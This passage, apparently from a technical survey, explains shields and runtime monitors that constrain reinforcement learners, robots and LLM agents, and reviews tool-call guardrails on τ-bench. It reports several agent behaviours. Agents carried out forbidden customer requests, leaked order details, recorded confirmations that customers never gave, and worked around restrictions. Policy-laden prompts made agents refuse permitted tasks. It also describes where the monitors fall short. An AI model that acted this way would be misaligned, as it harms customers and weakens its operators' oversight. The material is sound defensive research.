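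The network that imitates the preconditions may choose an action whose precondition is false. The other two versions are guaranteed not to, but Oswald and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only if the preconditions are correct and the software correctly recognises the facts in them.

### Reading the facts from images

The party robot's mask was simply given the fact that a guest is a child, but in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a model to recognise such facts while the reinforcement learner trains.

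One task is Sudoku with unlabeled images of handwritten digits. The designer supplies the preconditions, such as "write 1 in this cell only if its row and column contain no 1", and general constraints, such as "no cell contains two numbers".

1. A neural network reads the image and sets the probabilities in a logical circuit. The circuit gives a probability of zero to any combination of facts that breaks the general constraints.
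2. The circuit returns the most probable combination of facts, $\hat m$.
3. The mask sets $C_a(\hat m)$ to 1 if the precondition of action $a$ is true in $\hat m$, and to 0 otherwise.
4. The learner's probabilities $\pi(s,a)$ become

$$\pi^+(s,a)=\frac{\pi(s,a)\,C_a(\hat m)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(s,a')\,C_{a'}(\hat m)}.$$

After the action, the environment reports only whether the action led to a violation. The network trains on these reports. If the action was harmless, the network raises its estimate of the probability that the precondition was true, and otherwise it lowers the estimate. A single report can affect several actions. In one test, Han and colleagues trained on a single forbidden move. A learner with a penalty became less likely to repeat that move, while theirs also avoided three related ones.

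The experiments covered 16 tasks, including Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard and colouring graphs. With the mask, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 14.9% to 100% for the same learning algorithm without it. On the largest image Sudoku, with a 5×5 board and 125 possible actions, the rate was 2.5% with the mask, 100% without it and 53.7% for the best competing method.

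These low rates do not guarantee compliance. The network has to see violations to learn what the facts look like, and Han and colleagues report that most of its errors come early in training. The method therefore suits a simulator better than a machine that must never break the rule.

Their preconditions concern only the present, and they leave temporal logic to future work. Adding it would make recognition errors last longer, because a stored bit preserves them. Suppose the network wrongly reports an $a$ in 1% of steps, independently. One false report blocks $b$ permanently under the rule "never $b$ after $a$", and the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 63%. A false report blocks $b$ for only three steps if the rule is a minimum gap of three steps, so $b$ is wrongly unavailable about 3% of the time. Missed events are more dangerous. If the network overlooks the only $a$,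 the first rule wrongly permits $b$ for the rest of the run, while the gap rule does so only for the next three steps.

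## A navigation robot that must always have a safe action left

An enforcer that blocks actions needs at least one action it can allow. The first mask for the water tank allowed no action at 95 litres, and nothing in the method revealed the error. Some systems have a default action for these cases, such as braking in a car, but a default is not always safe for a robot that moves among obstacles.

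In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check before deployment that a shield can never run out of permitted actions. Their main test case is a robot that has to reach a target in an unfamiliar room without a map. The robot measures the distance to obstacles along 23 laser beams and, at each step, chooses how far to turn and move.

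### Realizability

A rule is satisfiable if at least one trace obeys it. It is realizable if the controller can obey it whatever the environment does. "Never touch another vehicle" is satisfiable, but not realizable if the other vehicle is faster and may chase the robot.

Kim and colleagues write the rule as a condition $\varphi(a,o,h)$ on the action $a$, the observation $o$ and the shield's record of earlier steps $h$. The shield always has a permitted action if

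$$\forall o\;\forall h\;\exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h).$$

A shield that always returns a safe action is called a proper shield. If the robot could reach a state with no safe action left, the engineers have to change the rules or the system before the robot runs.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. The tank's shield avoids states that have no safe action, whereas this check requires that no such states exist. The check also covers combinations of observations and records that the robot could never reach. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore reject rules that would never cause a problem.

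A minimum gap can be unrealizable because it is too long. Suppose a robot moves on a line divided into four zones and can reach any zone in one step. A rule forbids it from being in the same zone again for the next $i$ steps. If $i=3$, the robot can visit the four zones in rotation forever. If $i=4$, it must be in a different zone at each of any five consecutive steps, which is impossible with only four zones.

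### From finite lists to real numbers

The tank's shield distinguished 100 whole-litre levels. Rounding each of the robot's 23 distances to ten levels would give $10^{23}$ combinations for the distances alone. Such coarse rounding would also make the shield either unsafe or needlessly strict.

LTL modulo theories avoids the rounding by allowing arithmetic comparisons where LTL has propositions. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from such formulas by translating them into ordinary LTL. In their example, the environment picks a whole number $x$ at each step and the controller answers with a whole number $y$. The rule is

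$$\mathsf{G}\big((x<10\to\mathsf{X}\,(y>9))\land(x\ge 10\to y\le x)\big).$$

$x$ can take infinitely many values, but the rule contains only three different comparisons: $x<10$ (whose negation is $x\ge 10$), $y>9$ and $y\le x$. The values of $x$ fall into three groups according to which combinations of truth values the controller can achieve for these comparisons.

| Environment picks | Controller can choose |
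|---|---|
| $x\le 8$ | $y\le x$, or $x<y\le 9$, or $y>9$ |
| $x=9$ | $y\le 9$, or $y>9$ |
| $x\ge 10$ | $y\le 9$, or $10\le y\le x$, or $y>x$ |

In ordinary synthesis, the three groups can serve as the environment's moves and the ranges on the right as the controller's moves. The translation preserves realizability, so a shield exists for the arithmetic rule exactly when one exists for the LTL version.

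While the system runs, the shield finds the group that $x$ belongs to and checks whether the controller's $y$ is in a permitted range. If not, an arithmetic solver computes a replacement. Suppose $x$ was 5 at the last step and is 10 now, and the controller proposes 11. The first half of the rule requires $y>9$ and the second requires $y\le 10$, so the shield outputs 10. When several values are permitted, the solver can return the one closest to the controller's choice.

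Engineers can save computation by treating $x\le 8$ like $x=9$, which leaves the controller fewer options. The shield remains sound, but it may then replace $y=2$ at $x=0$, even though $y=2$ breaks no rule there.

A robot's motion adds a difficulty, because its new position is its old position plus its last movement. Formulas that refer to numbers from the previous step can chain such references back without limit, and no algorithm can decide realizability for all of them. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the next position in advance. For each region $r$ in the rule, they write

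$$\mathsf{G}\big((x+a)\in r\to\mathsf{X}\,(x\in r)\big),$$

which compares numbers only within a single step. They prove that realizability is decidable for every formula that engineers can rewrite in this way. The method requires that the present state and action fully determine the next values that matter for the rule.

### The robot's rules

The robot first turns by $a_{\text{turn}}$, where positive values mean right, and then moves by $a_{\text{move}}$, where positive values mean forward. Let $l_i$ be the distance that beam $i$ measures. Two of its rules are:

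- **Turning right:** if $l_i\le T_i$ for any beam $i$, then $a_{\text{turn}}\le 0$. The engineers compute each threshold $T_i$ from the area that the robot sweeps in its largest possible turn.
- **Moving forward:** for every beam at the front,

$$l_i\,|\cos\theta_i'|\le \tfrac{W}{2}\;\to\; a_{\text{move}}+H<l_i\,|\sin\theta_i'|.$$

Here $W$ is the robot's width, $H$ is the sensor's forward offset, and $\theta_i'$ is the beam's angle after the turn, measured from the robot's left. The left side of the formula tests whether the obstacle is in the robot's path. If a beam pointing straight ahead measures 0.5 metres and $H$ is 0.1, the robot must move less than 0.4 metres. Similar rules cover left turns and backward moves.

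None of these rules depends on earlier actions. A further rule does: the robot may not repeat an action in the same place within the next $L$ steps. The shield divides positions and headings into cells, and does the same with actions. For each pose cell $p$ and action cell $u$, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\big((p\land u)\to\neg\mathsf{Y}\,\mathsf{P}^{\le L-1}(p\land u)\big).$$

This is a minimum gap between identical actions, and the shield enforces it by storing the last $L$ poses and actions. It is meant to keep the robot making progress, because a robot that only avoids collisions may move back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time runs out.

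The gap also puts realizability at risk. Standing still satisfies the collision rules as long as the robot is not touching anything, so those rules always leave one action. But once the robot has stood still, the gap forbids it from doing so again in the same place for $L$ steps, and obstacles may rule out every other action.

Kim and colleagues compared testing with the formal check by running 500 episodes with each of nine settings and counting those in which the shield found no permitted action.

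| Stored steps ($L$) | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 stored steps and 30 action cells, the shield never failed in testing, but the check showed that it could fail, because 100 steps are enough to block all 30 cells in one place. For their other experiments, Kim and colleagues used a setting that passed the check.

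A rule that fails still has to be rewritten by hand, and they say a main limitation is the difficulty of finding rules that are both reasonable and realizable. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses the related problem of explaining to engineers why no shield exists for their rules.

### Collisions, success and computing time

Kim and colleagues tested five controllers, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Two of the controllers were fully trained, and another two had not finished training. The fifth was a trained controller without its distance readings, which made it likely to crash, though the shield still received those readings.

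| Controller | No shield: success / collisions | Collision rules | Plus minimum gap | Plus closest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Expert B | 88% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| Partly trained A | 77% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 79% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| Partly trained B | 85% / 4% | 85% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Without distance readings | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

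In the last column, an optimizer picks the permitted action whose turn is closest to the one the controller chose. In the two columns before it, the shield uses whichever permitted action the solver finds. This difference matters most for the controller without distance readings, presumably because the shield corrects it so often.

The 1% of collisions in the last row happened even though the rules were realizable. Twenty-three beams around a full circle are about 16 degrees apart, which leaves 27-centimetre gaps at a distance of one metre, so the corner of an obstacle can fit between two beams. Kim and colleagues expect that more beams would prevent these collisions.

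The five best of 50 controllers trained with an explicit limit on collisions still collided in 5–9% of runs. In a second task, four simulated agents had to cross a shared space without coming too close to each other. The shield eliminated collisions and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. This comparison favours the shield, since the agents had not learned to avoid collisions and a single collision ended the run.

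Computing time is an open problem for the robot. Kim and colleagues give the optimizer a time limit and use the solver's first answer if time runs out, but they set no limit for the solver. On 13 smaller specifications, Rodríguez and colleagues needed an average of 0.16 milliseconds to compute an output, and only slightly longer to find the closest one. The robot's formulas multiply variables and contain many more conditions, so these times may not apply to the robot.

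*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the main computational overhead in similar tasks comes from calling the shield before every decision, not from building it. The method reduces this overhead by identifying in advance the regions where the trained controller is safe and calling the shield only elsewhere.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the ways of correcting an action into three types. Replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a random choice or come from a fallback controller. Projection chooses the safe action closest to the learner's:

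$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1,$$

where $\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$ means that a safety check has approved $\hat a$ in state $s$. Masking restricts the learner to safe actions in the first place. With a finite list, the mask deletes entries. With a continuous range, it can shrink the whole range to fit the safe part:

$$\tilde a=\min A_s+\frac{a-\min A}{\max A-\min A}\,(\max A_s-\min A_s),$$

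where $A$ is the full range and $A_s$ the safe one. For a robot that can turn by up to 30 degrees either way but can safely turn by only 10, the methods give these results:

| Learner's choice | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24° | a random angle from −10° to 10°, or a fallback | 10° | 8° |
| 6° | 6° | 6° | 2° |

Masking by shrinking changes even the safe choice of 6 degrees, so it is not transparent. This version also requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the safe turns ranged from −30 to 10 degrees, the mask would have to discard those below −10.

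The paper compares the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three prevented every violation, while the unprotected learners still committed some after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often.

Projection places the action at the edge of the safe range, so the next step often has few safe actions. After several unsafe choices in a row, hardly any may remain. Small numerical errors can then keep the optimizer from finding a solution, even if one exists in theory. The paper recommends keeping a fallback controller for this case.

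Kim and colleagues' closest-action method is also a projection, and it never lowered their success rates. However, their controllers were already trained, so they could not benefit from the extra exploration that random replacement provides during training. The two results are compatible because random replacement may help a learner explore, while projection stays closer to the actions a trained controller selects.

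On the drone task, penalizing each intervention raised the reward under both replacement and projection above the unprotected learners' average. Oh and colleagues' proof implies that such penalties are unnecessary in the long run, but the penalties helped in training runs of limited length. Both benchmark tasks are small, so the ranking may differ for more complex systems.

### When every action carries some risk

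If the robot shares its corridors with vehicles that move unpredictably, there may be no action that is certain to avoid a collision. A shield that must guarantee safety would then be unrealizable. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses a shield that computes, for each action, the probability of a violation within the next $k$ steps, assuming that the learner makes the safest choices afterwards. This requires a model of how likely the other vehicles are to make each move.

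With $v(a)$ for this probability and $v_{\min}$ for its lowest value among the available actions, the shield allows action $a$ if

$$\delta\,v(a)\le v_{\min},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. The safest action always passes this test, so the shield never runs out of actions.

For example, a robot at a junction can take one of three corridors:

- **Left:** another vehicle enters with a probability of 20%. The robot can then retreat, with a 10% risk of collision, or carry on, with a 40% risk. The safest choice gives $0.2\cdot 0.1=2\%$.
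- **Middle:** a vehicle enters with a probability of 10%, and half of these encounters end in a collision. The risk is 5%.
- **Right:** a vehicle enters with a probability of 30% and certainly hits the robot. The risk is 30%.

The best achievable probabilities of staying safe are therefore 98%, 95% and 70%. With $\delta=0.2$, the shield allows any risk up to $0.02/0.2=10\%$, so it blocks only the right corridor. With $\delta=0.5$, the limit is 4% and only the left corridor remains.

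The relative test behaves oddly at the extremes. If one action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small. If the safest action has a 50% risk and $\delta=0.5$, the shield allows even an action that is certain to cause a collision. The paper also describes an absolute threshold $\lambda$. With this threshold, the shield allows actions with a risk of at most $\lambda$, or only the safest action if none qualifies.

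Computing these values for every state in advance can take hours, so the shield computes them while the system runs. As soon as the robot enters a corridor, the shield starts analysing the junction at the other end, taking into account every move other vehicles might make in the meantime. It can update the results when a vehicle commits to a direction. The paper gives no upper limit on the computing time, so the robot must be able to wait if the analysis is not ready.

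The experiments used a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each snake collects apples and tries not to crash. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but 20 steps took up to about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. With a 15-step shield, a simple learner never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while a learner without a shield won 54.

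A second series of experiments, with neural networks, showed that a shield can be too cautious. A shield with a threshold of 1% kept the snake away from apples whenever reaching them was slightly risky, which gave the opponent time to finish first. The learner earned slightly more reward in training with a threshold of 50%. Once the shields were removed, networks trained with a shield in most cases crashed more often than networks trained without one.

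### Risks beyond the horizon

The shield's calculation leaves out any violation more than $k$ steps ahead. A shield for the water tank with a horizon of only two seconds would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, because the possible overflow comes one second beyond that horizon. For a minimum gap like the valve's, the horizon must be at least as long as the gap.

Small risks also add up. If a robot takes an independent 2% risk of collision at each of 100 junctions, the probability of at least one collision is 87%. Over unlimited time, a collision is often certain, which is why the shield uses a finite horizon.

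Even within the horizon, the computed risk can understate the actual risk. The 2% for the left corridor assumes that the robot retreats when a vehicle enters. Retreating at that point carries a 10% risk and carrying on a 40% risk, and with $\delta=0.2$ the shield allows both. A learner that always carries on faces a risk of $0.2\cdot 0.4=8\%$, which is higher than in the middle corridor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that shields that judge each decision separately, as this one does, guarantee no overall level of safety, and develops shields that provide such a guarantee.

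*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives an overall guarantee. Its shield keeps the probability of staying safe above a chosen level, during and after learning, by adding safety information to the learner's state. It needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with models that give only a range for each probability. If no action is safe enough, its shield allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one available.

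When no complete model exists, a learned estimate can extend how many steps ahead a shield checks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shield that typically checks only one or a few steps ahead. It uses that shield's one-step risks to train a second model, which estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with the original shield, and the learner performed its task equally well. However, an error in the second model's estimates can let a dangerous sequence through.

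## A customer-service agent that must identify the customer before opening an order

Unlike a robot among obstacles, an online shop's customer-service agent always has a safe action left, because it can write to the customer or hand the conversation to a human. It also needs no model of its surroundings to follow a rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order", because only the agent's own call can break it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks such rules while a language model writes its tool calls.

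Breaking the rule can leak private data. In one test, a customer asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent opened the order without identifying the customer and revealed the order's details, even though a second model was checking the agent's calls.

### The rule and its three conditions

The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. In Agent-C's notation, such a rule has the form `before(call, when, f: earlier call, conditions)`. The label `f` lets the conditions refer to the earlier call's result. For the tool that opens an order, the email version has these parts:

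| Part | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| call | `get_order_details(order_id = o)` | the restricted tool, which opens order `o` |
| when | `True` | the rule applies to every call to this tool |
| earlier call | `find_user_id_by_email(email = .*)` | the agent must have looked up a customer before, with any email address |
| first condition | `output(f) != "Error: user not found"` | the identification succeeded, so the lookup returned a customer's ID and no error message |
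| second condition | `state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)` | the customer owns the order, so the shop's database lists the same ID as the owner |
| third condition | `state(exists_order(o)) == true` | the order exists |

The second condition nearly implies the other two. For an order that doesn't exist, the ownership function returns an error message, which never equals a customer's ID. The other two conditions guard against the case where both functions return the same error message, such as "not found", and a failed identification therefore matches a nonexistent order.

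The word "state" marks a value from the shop's database, which the rule reads through read-only functions supplied by the tools' developers. A rule that used only the trace could check that someone had identified themselves, but often couldn't check that the order was theirs, because the owner's ID may not appear in the conversation.

### Checking one proposed call

In another test, a customer wants to exchange two tea kettles and gives the order number. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, first tries to open the order. Agent-C handles this call in five steps:

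1. It parses the model's text to find the tool's name and arguments, and checks that each argument has the right type.
2. It queries the shop's database for the order's owner and whether the order exists.
3. It combines the rules with a description of the trace, in which the proposed call is the newest event. Both are formulas of first-order logic.
4. It asks Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, whether any continuation of this trace obeys the rules.
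5. If one does, Agent-C runs the call and adds the result to the trace. Otherwise it discards the call and makes the model generate another.

In first-order logic, the rule becomes

$$\forall t\,\big(\textit{tool}_t=\textit{open}\to\exists t'<t:\ \textit{tool}_{t'}=\textit{identify}\land\textit{result}_{t'}\ne\textit{error}\land\textit{owner}_t=\textit{result}_{t'}\land\textit{exists}_t\big).$$

This has the same structure as a past formula with "once". The solver's answers for the tea kettles and for one further request are:

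| Proposed call | What the trace and database show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| open the order | no earlier identification | reject |
| identify the customer by name and postcode | no rule restricts this tool | run |
| open the order | the identified customer owns it | run |
| open someone else's order | the owner's ID is different | reject |

Agent-C rejects a call only if no continuation could comply, the same condition under which a three-verdict monitor reports "violated". It is therefore sound and, as long as the solver finds an answer, transparent. If the solver finds no answer within its two-minute limit, Agent-C discards the call, which may have been harmless.

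Agent-C allows an action if its solver can find any future tool results that would let the agent obey the rules. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens, and closing a file requires a permission that another tool may refuse. Agent-C lets the agent open the file because the permission might be granted. In the terms of the robot example, it checks that the rules are still satisfiable, which is weaker than checking that they are realizable. The difference doesn't matter for the identification rule, because the agent can always obey it by not opening the order.

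### Making the model generate another call

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone can download an open-weight model, read these probabilities and rewind the model's text, and Agent-C uses this access to backtrack. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If a complete call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and makes the same call less likely on the next attempt. The model doesn't have to process the conversation again.

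Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to discard the whole call and send the entire prompt again. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B. Both enforced the rules, but resampling whole calls used more text and completed fewer tasks.

| Method | Tokens read per model call (shop / airline) | Tokens written (shop / airline) | Tasks completed (shop / airline) |
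|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4,156 / 3,885 | 359 / 415 | 42.1% / 39.3% |
| Resampling | 5,437 / 6,522 | 600 / 899 | 36.5% / 36.7% |

If the retries run out, Agent-C calls a tool named "emit_error", which only returns a message with possible reasons for the failure. No rule mentions this tool, so the trace stays compliant. The message becomes part of the model's next prompt, and the model can try something else.

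This error message is probably more important than the retries for closed models. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token. The same prompt will then often produce the same forbidden call, until the error message changes the prompt.

Agent-C also has an "after" rule, which can require, for example, that the agent close a file after opening it. When the model writes a reply instead of a tool call, the solver checks whether the trace may end there. If a required action is still missing, the session ends in an error state. The proof that complete sessions comply does not cover this case, because Agent-C can refuse calls but cannot force the model to make one.

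### Results on τ-bench

τ-bench is a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another serves as the agent. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. They measured conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, and utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

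| Model | Conformance, all tasks | Utility, shop | Utility, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The conformance figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, which hides a large difference between them. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in 93.0% of the ordinary shop tasks but only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones. In 5 of those 17, it did what the customer wanted. With Agent-C, neither model completed any harmful task.

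The experiments on open-weight models compared Agent-C with two earlier guardrails. *DynaGuard* (2025) uses a second model to judge an agent's output. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing rules that a program enforces. The conformance figures are averages over three sizes of Qwen3, and the utility figures are for the largest.

| Guardrail | Conformance, all tasks | Utility, shop | Utility, airline |
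|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.8% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

Agent-C scores 100% by design, because it runs only calls that the solver has approved. The utility figures are a better measure of whether the method is practical. Utility improves partly because a task completed with a violation is defined as a failure. Even with Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about a fifth of the ordinary shop tasks and more than half of the airline tasks, because the agent must still work out which calls are right when wrong ones are blocked. The largest Qwen3 model took 44% longer per ordinary task with Agent-C than without a guardrail.

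All these models date from 2025, so the conformance rates without a guardrail say little about current models.

### Why AgentSpec and DynaGuard missed violations

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a financial transaction can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if it does, ask the user for confirmation. According to Kamath and colleagues, such rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools. In one adversarial task, a customer correctly identified herself and asked to return a laptop from an order that belonged to someone else. AgentSpec let the agent open the order because its rules did not compare the order's owner with the customer.

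Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves. Kekatos and colleagues note that AgentSpec supports some rules about earlier events and that a determined engineer could probably express more than its published tests show. The missed violations may therefore be partly due to how Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules.

DynaGuard takes a policy written in plain English, checks whether the agent's output violates it, and explains any violation so that the agent can revise its answer. It needs no formulas and can apply policies it did not see in training, but it is a model, and its verdicts can be wrong. In the camera example, it approved opening the order before the agent had identified the customer. In an airline task, it let the agent cancel another passenger's reservation as soon as the customer asked.

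DynaGuard also rejected many calls in tasks that the agent could have completed legitimately, which explains why its utility in the shop is lower than with no guardrail. A guardrail that relies on a model's judgement can allow forbidden calls and block legitimate ones in the same conversation.

### Newer systems based on temporal logic

Several systems from 2026 use temporal logic to specify rules for agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks traces of tool calls to measure and enforce compliance and to train agents to comply. Its opening example compares two agents that give the same answer, one after searching and reading files and the other without looking anything up, so only a check of the trace can tell them apart.

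*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a company's manual into LTL and constructs a game between the agent and its environment, as for the water valve's shield. In the paper's example, an agent booking travel for an employee must check the distance first. If it tries to book a train before doing so, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. Agents that receive only a refusal often repeat the blocked call until the task fails. For open-weight models, MENTOR can also raise the probability of useful calls by adapting the gradual pressure described for liveness shields.

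MENTOR was compared with AgentSpec and DynaGuard on newer models. For Gemma 4, an open-weight model, the table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts.

| Guardrail | Company operations | Shop tasks adapted from τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 16% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

On the same shop tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 23% to 26%. These figures have standard errors of several percentage points, and the comparison does not include Agent-C. The tasks have no live customer because MENTOR cannot check what an agent says in conversation.

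Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks each call against formulas of LTL on finite traces. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, in seven customer-service domains, using some tasks that the policy permitted and others that it forbade.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
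|---|---|---|
| no policy | 91% | 32% |
| policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The written policy made the agent refuse many permitted requests, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. τ²-bench scores only the final state of the database. By that measure, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it solved no task four times without breaking a rule. Most of this drop came from one minor rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7 solved 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three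 domains four times without a violation.

### A cooling-off period between two payments

A shop may also want a cooling-off period, such as no second payment within 24 hours of the first. An enforcer can deny an early payment just as it denies an early login, but not every language for writing agents' rules can express a minimum gap like this.

| Language | Can it state a gap of 24 hours? |
|---|---|
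| Agent-C | not directly |
| MENTOR's temporal rules | no, they count steps |
| ContrAgent | yes, with a clock outside its formal model |
| metric first-order temporal logic | yes |
| DynaGuard | yes, in English, but a model has to work out the times |

Agent-C cannot measure elapsed time because its events have no timestamps, and it cannot count steps because its language has no "next" operator. Counting steps would not help much, because a step is one tool call and an agent could satisfy a gap of three steps with three harmless lookups in a few seconds.

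Developers could get around this with a database function that returns the hours since the last payment. A rule would then require this value to be at least 24, just as the shop's existing rules require an order to be "pending" before the agent cancels it.

ContrAgent has a built-in function, "Since", that returns the time since an event. The rule could be written as

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\textit{pay}\to\text{Since}(\textit{pay})\ge 24\text{ hours}\big).$$

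The function has to measure the time since the previous payment, because the time since the current one is always zero. Before the first payment, it has to return a value that lets the rule allow that payment. Xiao and colleagues leave time out of their formal definitions, so an engineer would have to test both cases in the software.

Metric first-order temporal logic can express the gap directly. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that permits at most two operations of a device within six hours. Their monitor accepted operations at hours 0 and 2 and reported a third, at hour 5, as a violation. Changing the limit to one payment and the window to 24 hours turns the same formula into a cooling-off period. The researchers had to write the test logs themselves because the three collections of recorded agent runs they studied contain the order of the calls but not their times.

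### From a written policy to a formula

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into rules. They gave it the policy document, descriptions of the tools, a list of database functions and one finished rule with explanations. On the ordinary shop tasks, Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance (100%) and utility (42.1%) with these rules as with hand-written ones.

This test could miss a gap in the model's rule for opening a customer's profile. The hand-written rule requires the profile to belong to the customer who identified themselves. The model's rule, as printed in the paper, requires only that some identification succeeded, so it would allow the agent to open anyone's profile for an identified customer. Ordinary customers do not ask for this, and Kamath and colleagues did not report adversarial tests of the model's rules.

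The model also added six conditions, one of which requires the agent to look at the customer's profile before cancelling an order. It joined them with "or", which makes them almost useless, because the combined condition fails only if the agent uses all six tools they cover without looking at a profile first.

People make similar mistakes when they write rules by hand. Under the shop's policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The hand-written rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may check this itself, but Agent-C's guarantee doesn't cover that check.

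MENTOR checks for such errors before the agent runs. One model writes the formulas, and a second generates sample traces and labels each as compliant or not according to the manual. A program compares the formulas' verdicts with the labels, and the models revise whichever is wrong. This process would expose the missing ownership check if the second model generated a trace in which a customer asks for someone else's profile. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this and found that weaker models produced worse rules. They acknowledge that agreement on the samples does not prove the translation correct.

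ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a human to review. It also checks whether the rules contradict each other, but this check can't reveal missing rules.

### Limits of the guarantee

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after every call that Agent-C lets through. This guarantee depends on correctly written rules and correct information about the shop. Agent-C reads the database just before a call and assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime. If the warehouse ships an order between the check and the cancellation, the agent may cancel an order that is no longer pending.

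The customer's consent is harder to verify. The policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes an order, but a "yes" is only text in the conversation. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool that records the confirmation, and their rules require the agent to call it before changing the order. If the agent misunderstands the customer or never asks, it can record a confirmation that the customer did not give, and the trace still satisfies the rule.

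Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations for explicit permission from the customer before a change. They found it in 52.5% of the conversations, although 88.7% contained a change. Some of the difference may come from wordings their search did not recognise, but it suggests that agents cannot be relied on to ask first.

The guarantee also covers only the tools named in the rules. If the shop adds a search tool that displays order details, the agent can use it without identifying the customer until someone writes a rule for it. Blocking every tool without a rule would be safer. Agents sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping, as Anthropic reported in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

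Missing rules can be a bigger problem than errors in reading the trace. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded customer-service runs that had broken a policy, and ContrAgent detected about 75% of them. Perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded would have raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the undetected quarter to requirements their rules did not cover.

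Agent-C does not check the agent's messages either, so the agent could still promise a refund that the policy forbids. The identification is also weak, because a person who knows another customer's email address and order number satisfies all three conditions of the rule. None of the 17 adversarial shop tasks includes such a person.
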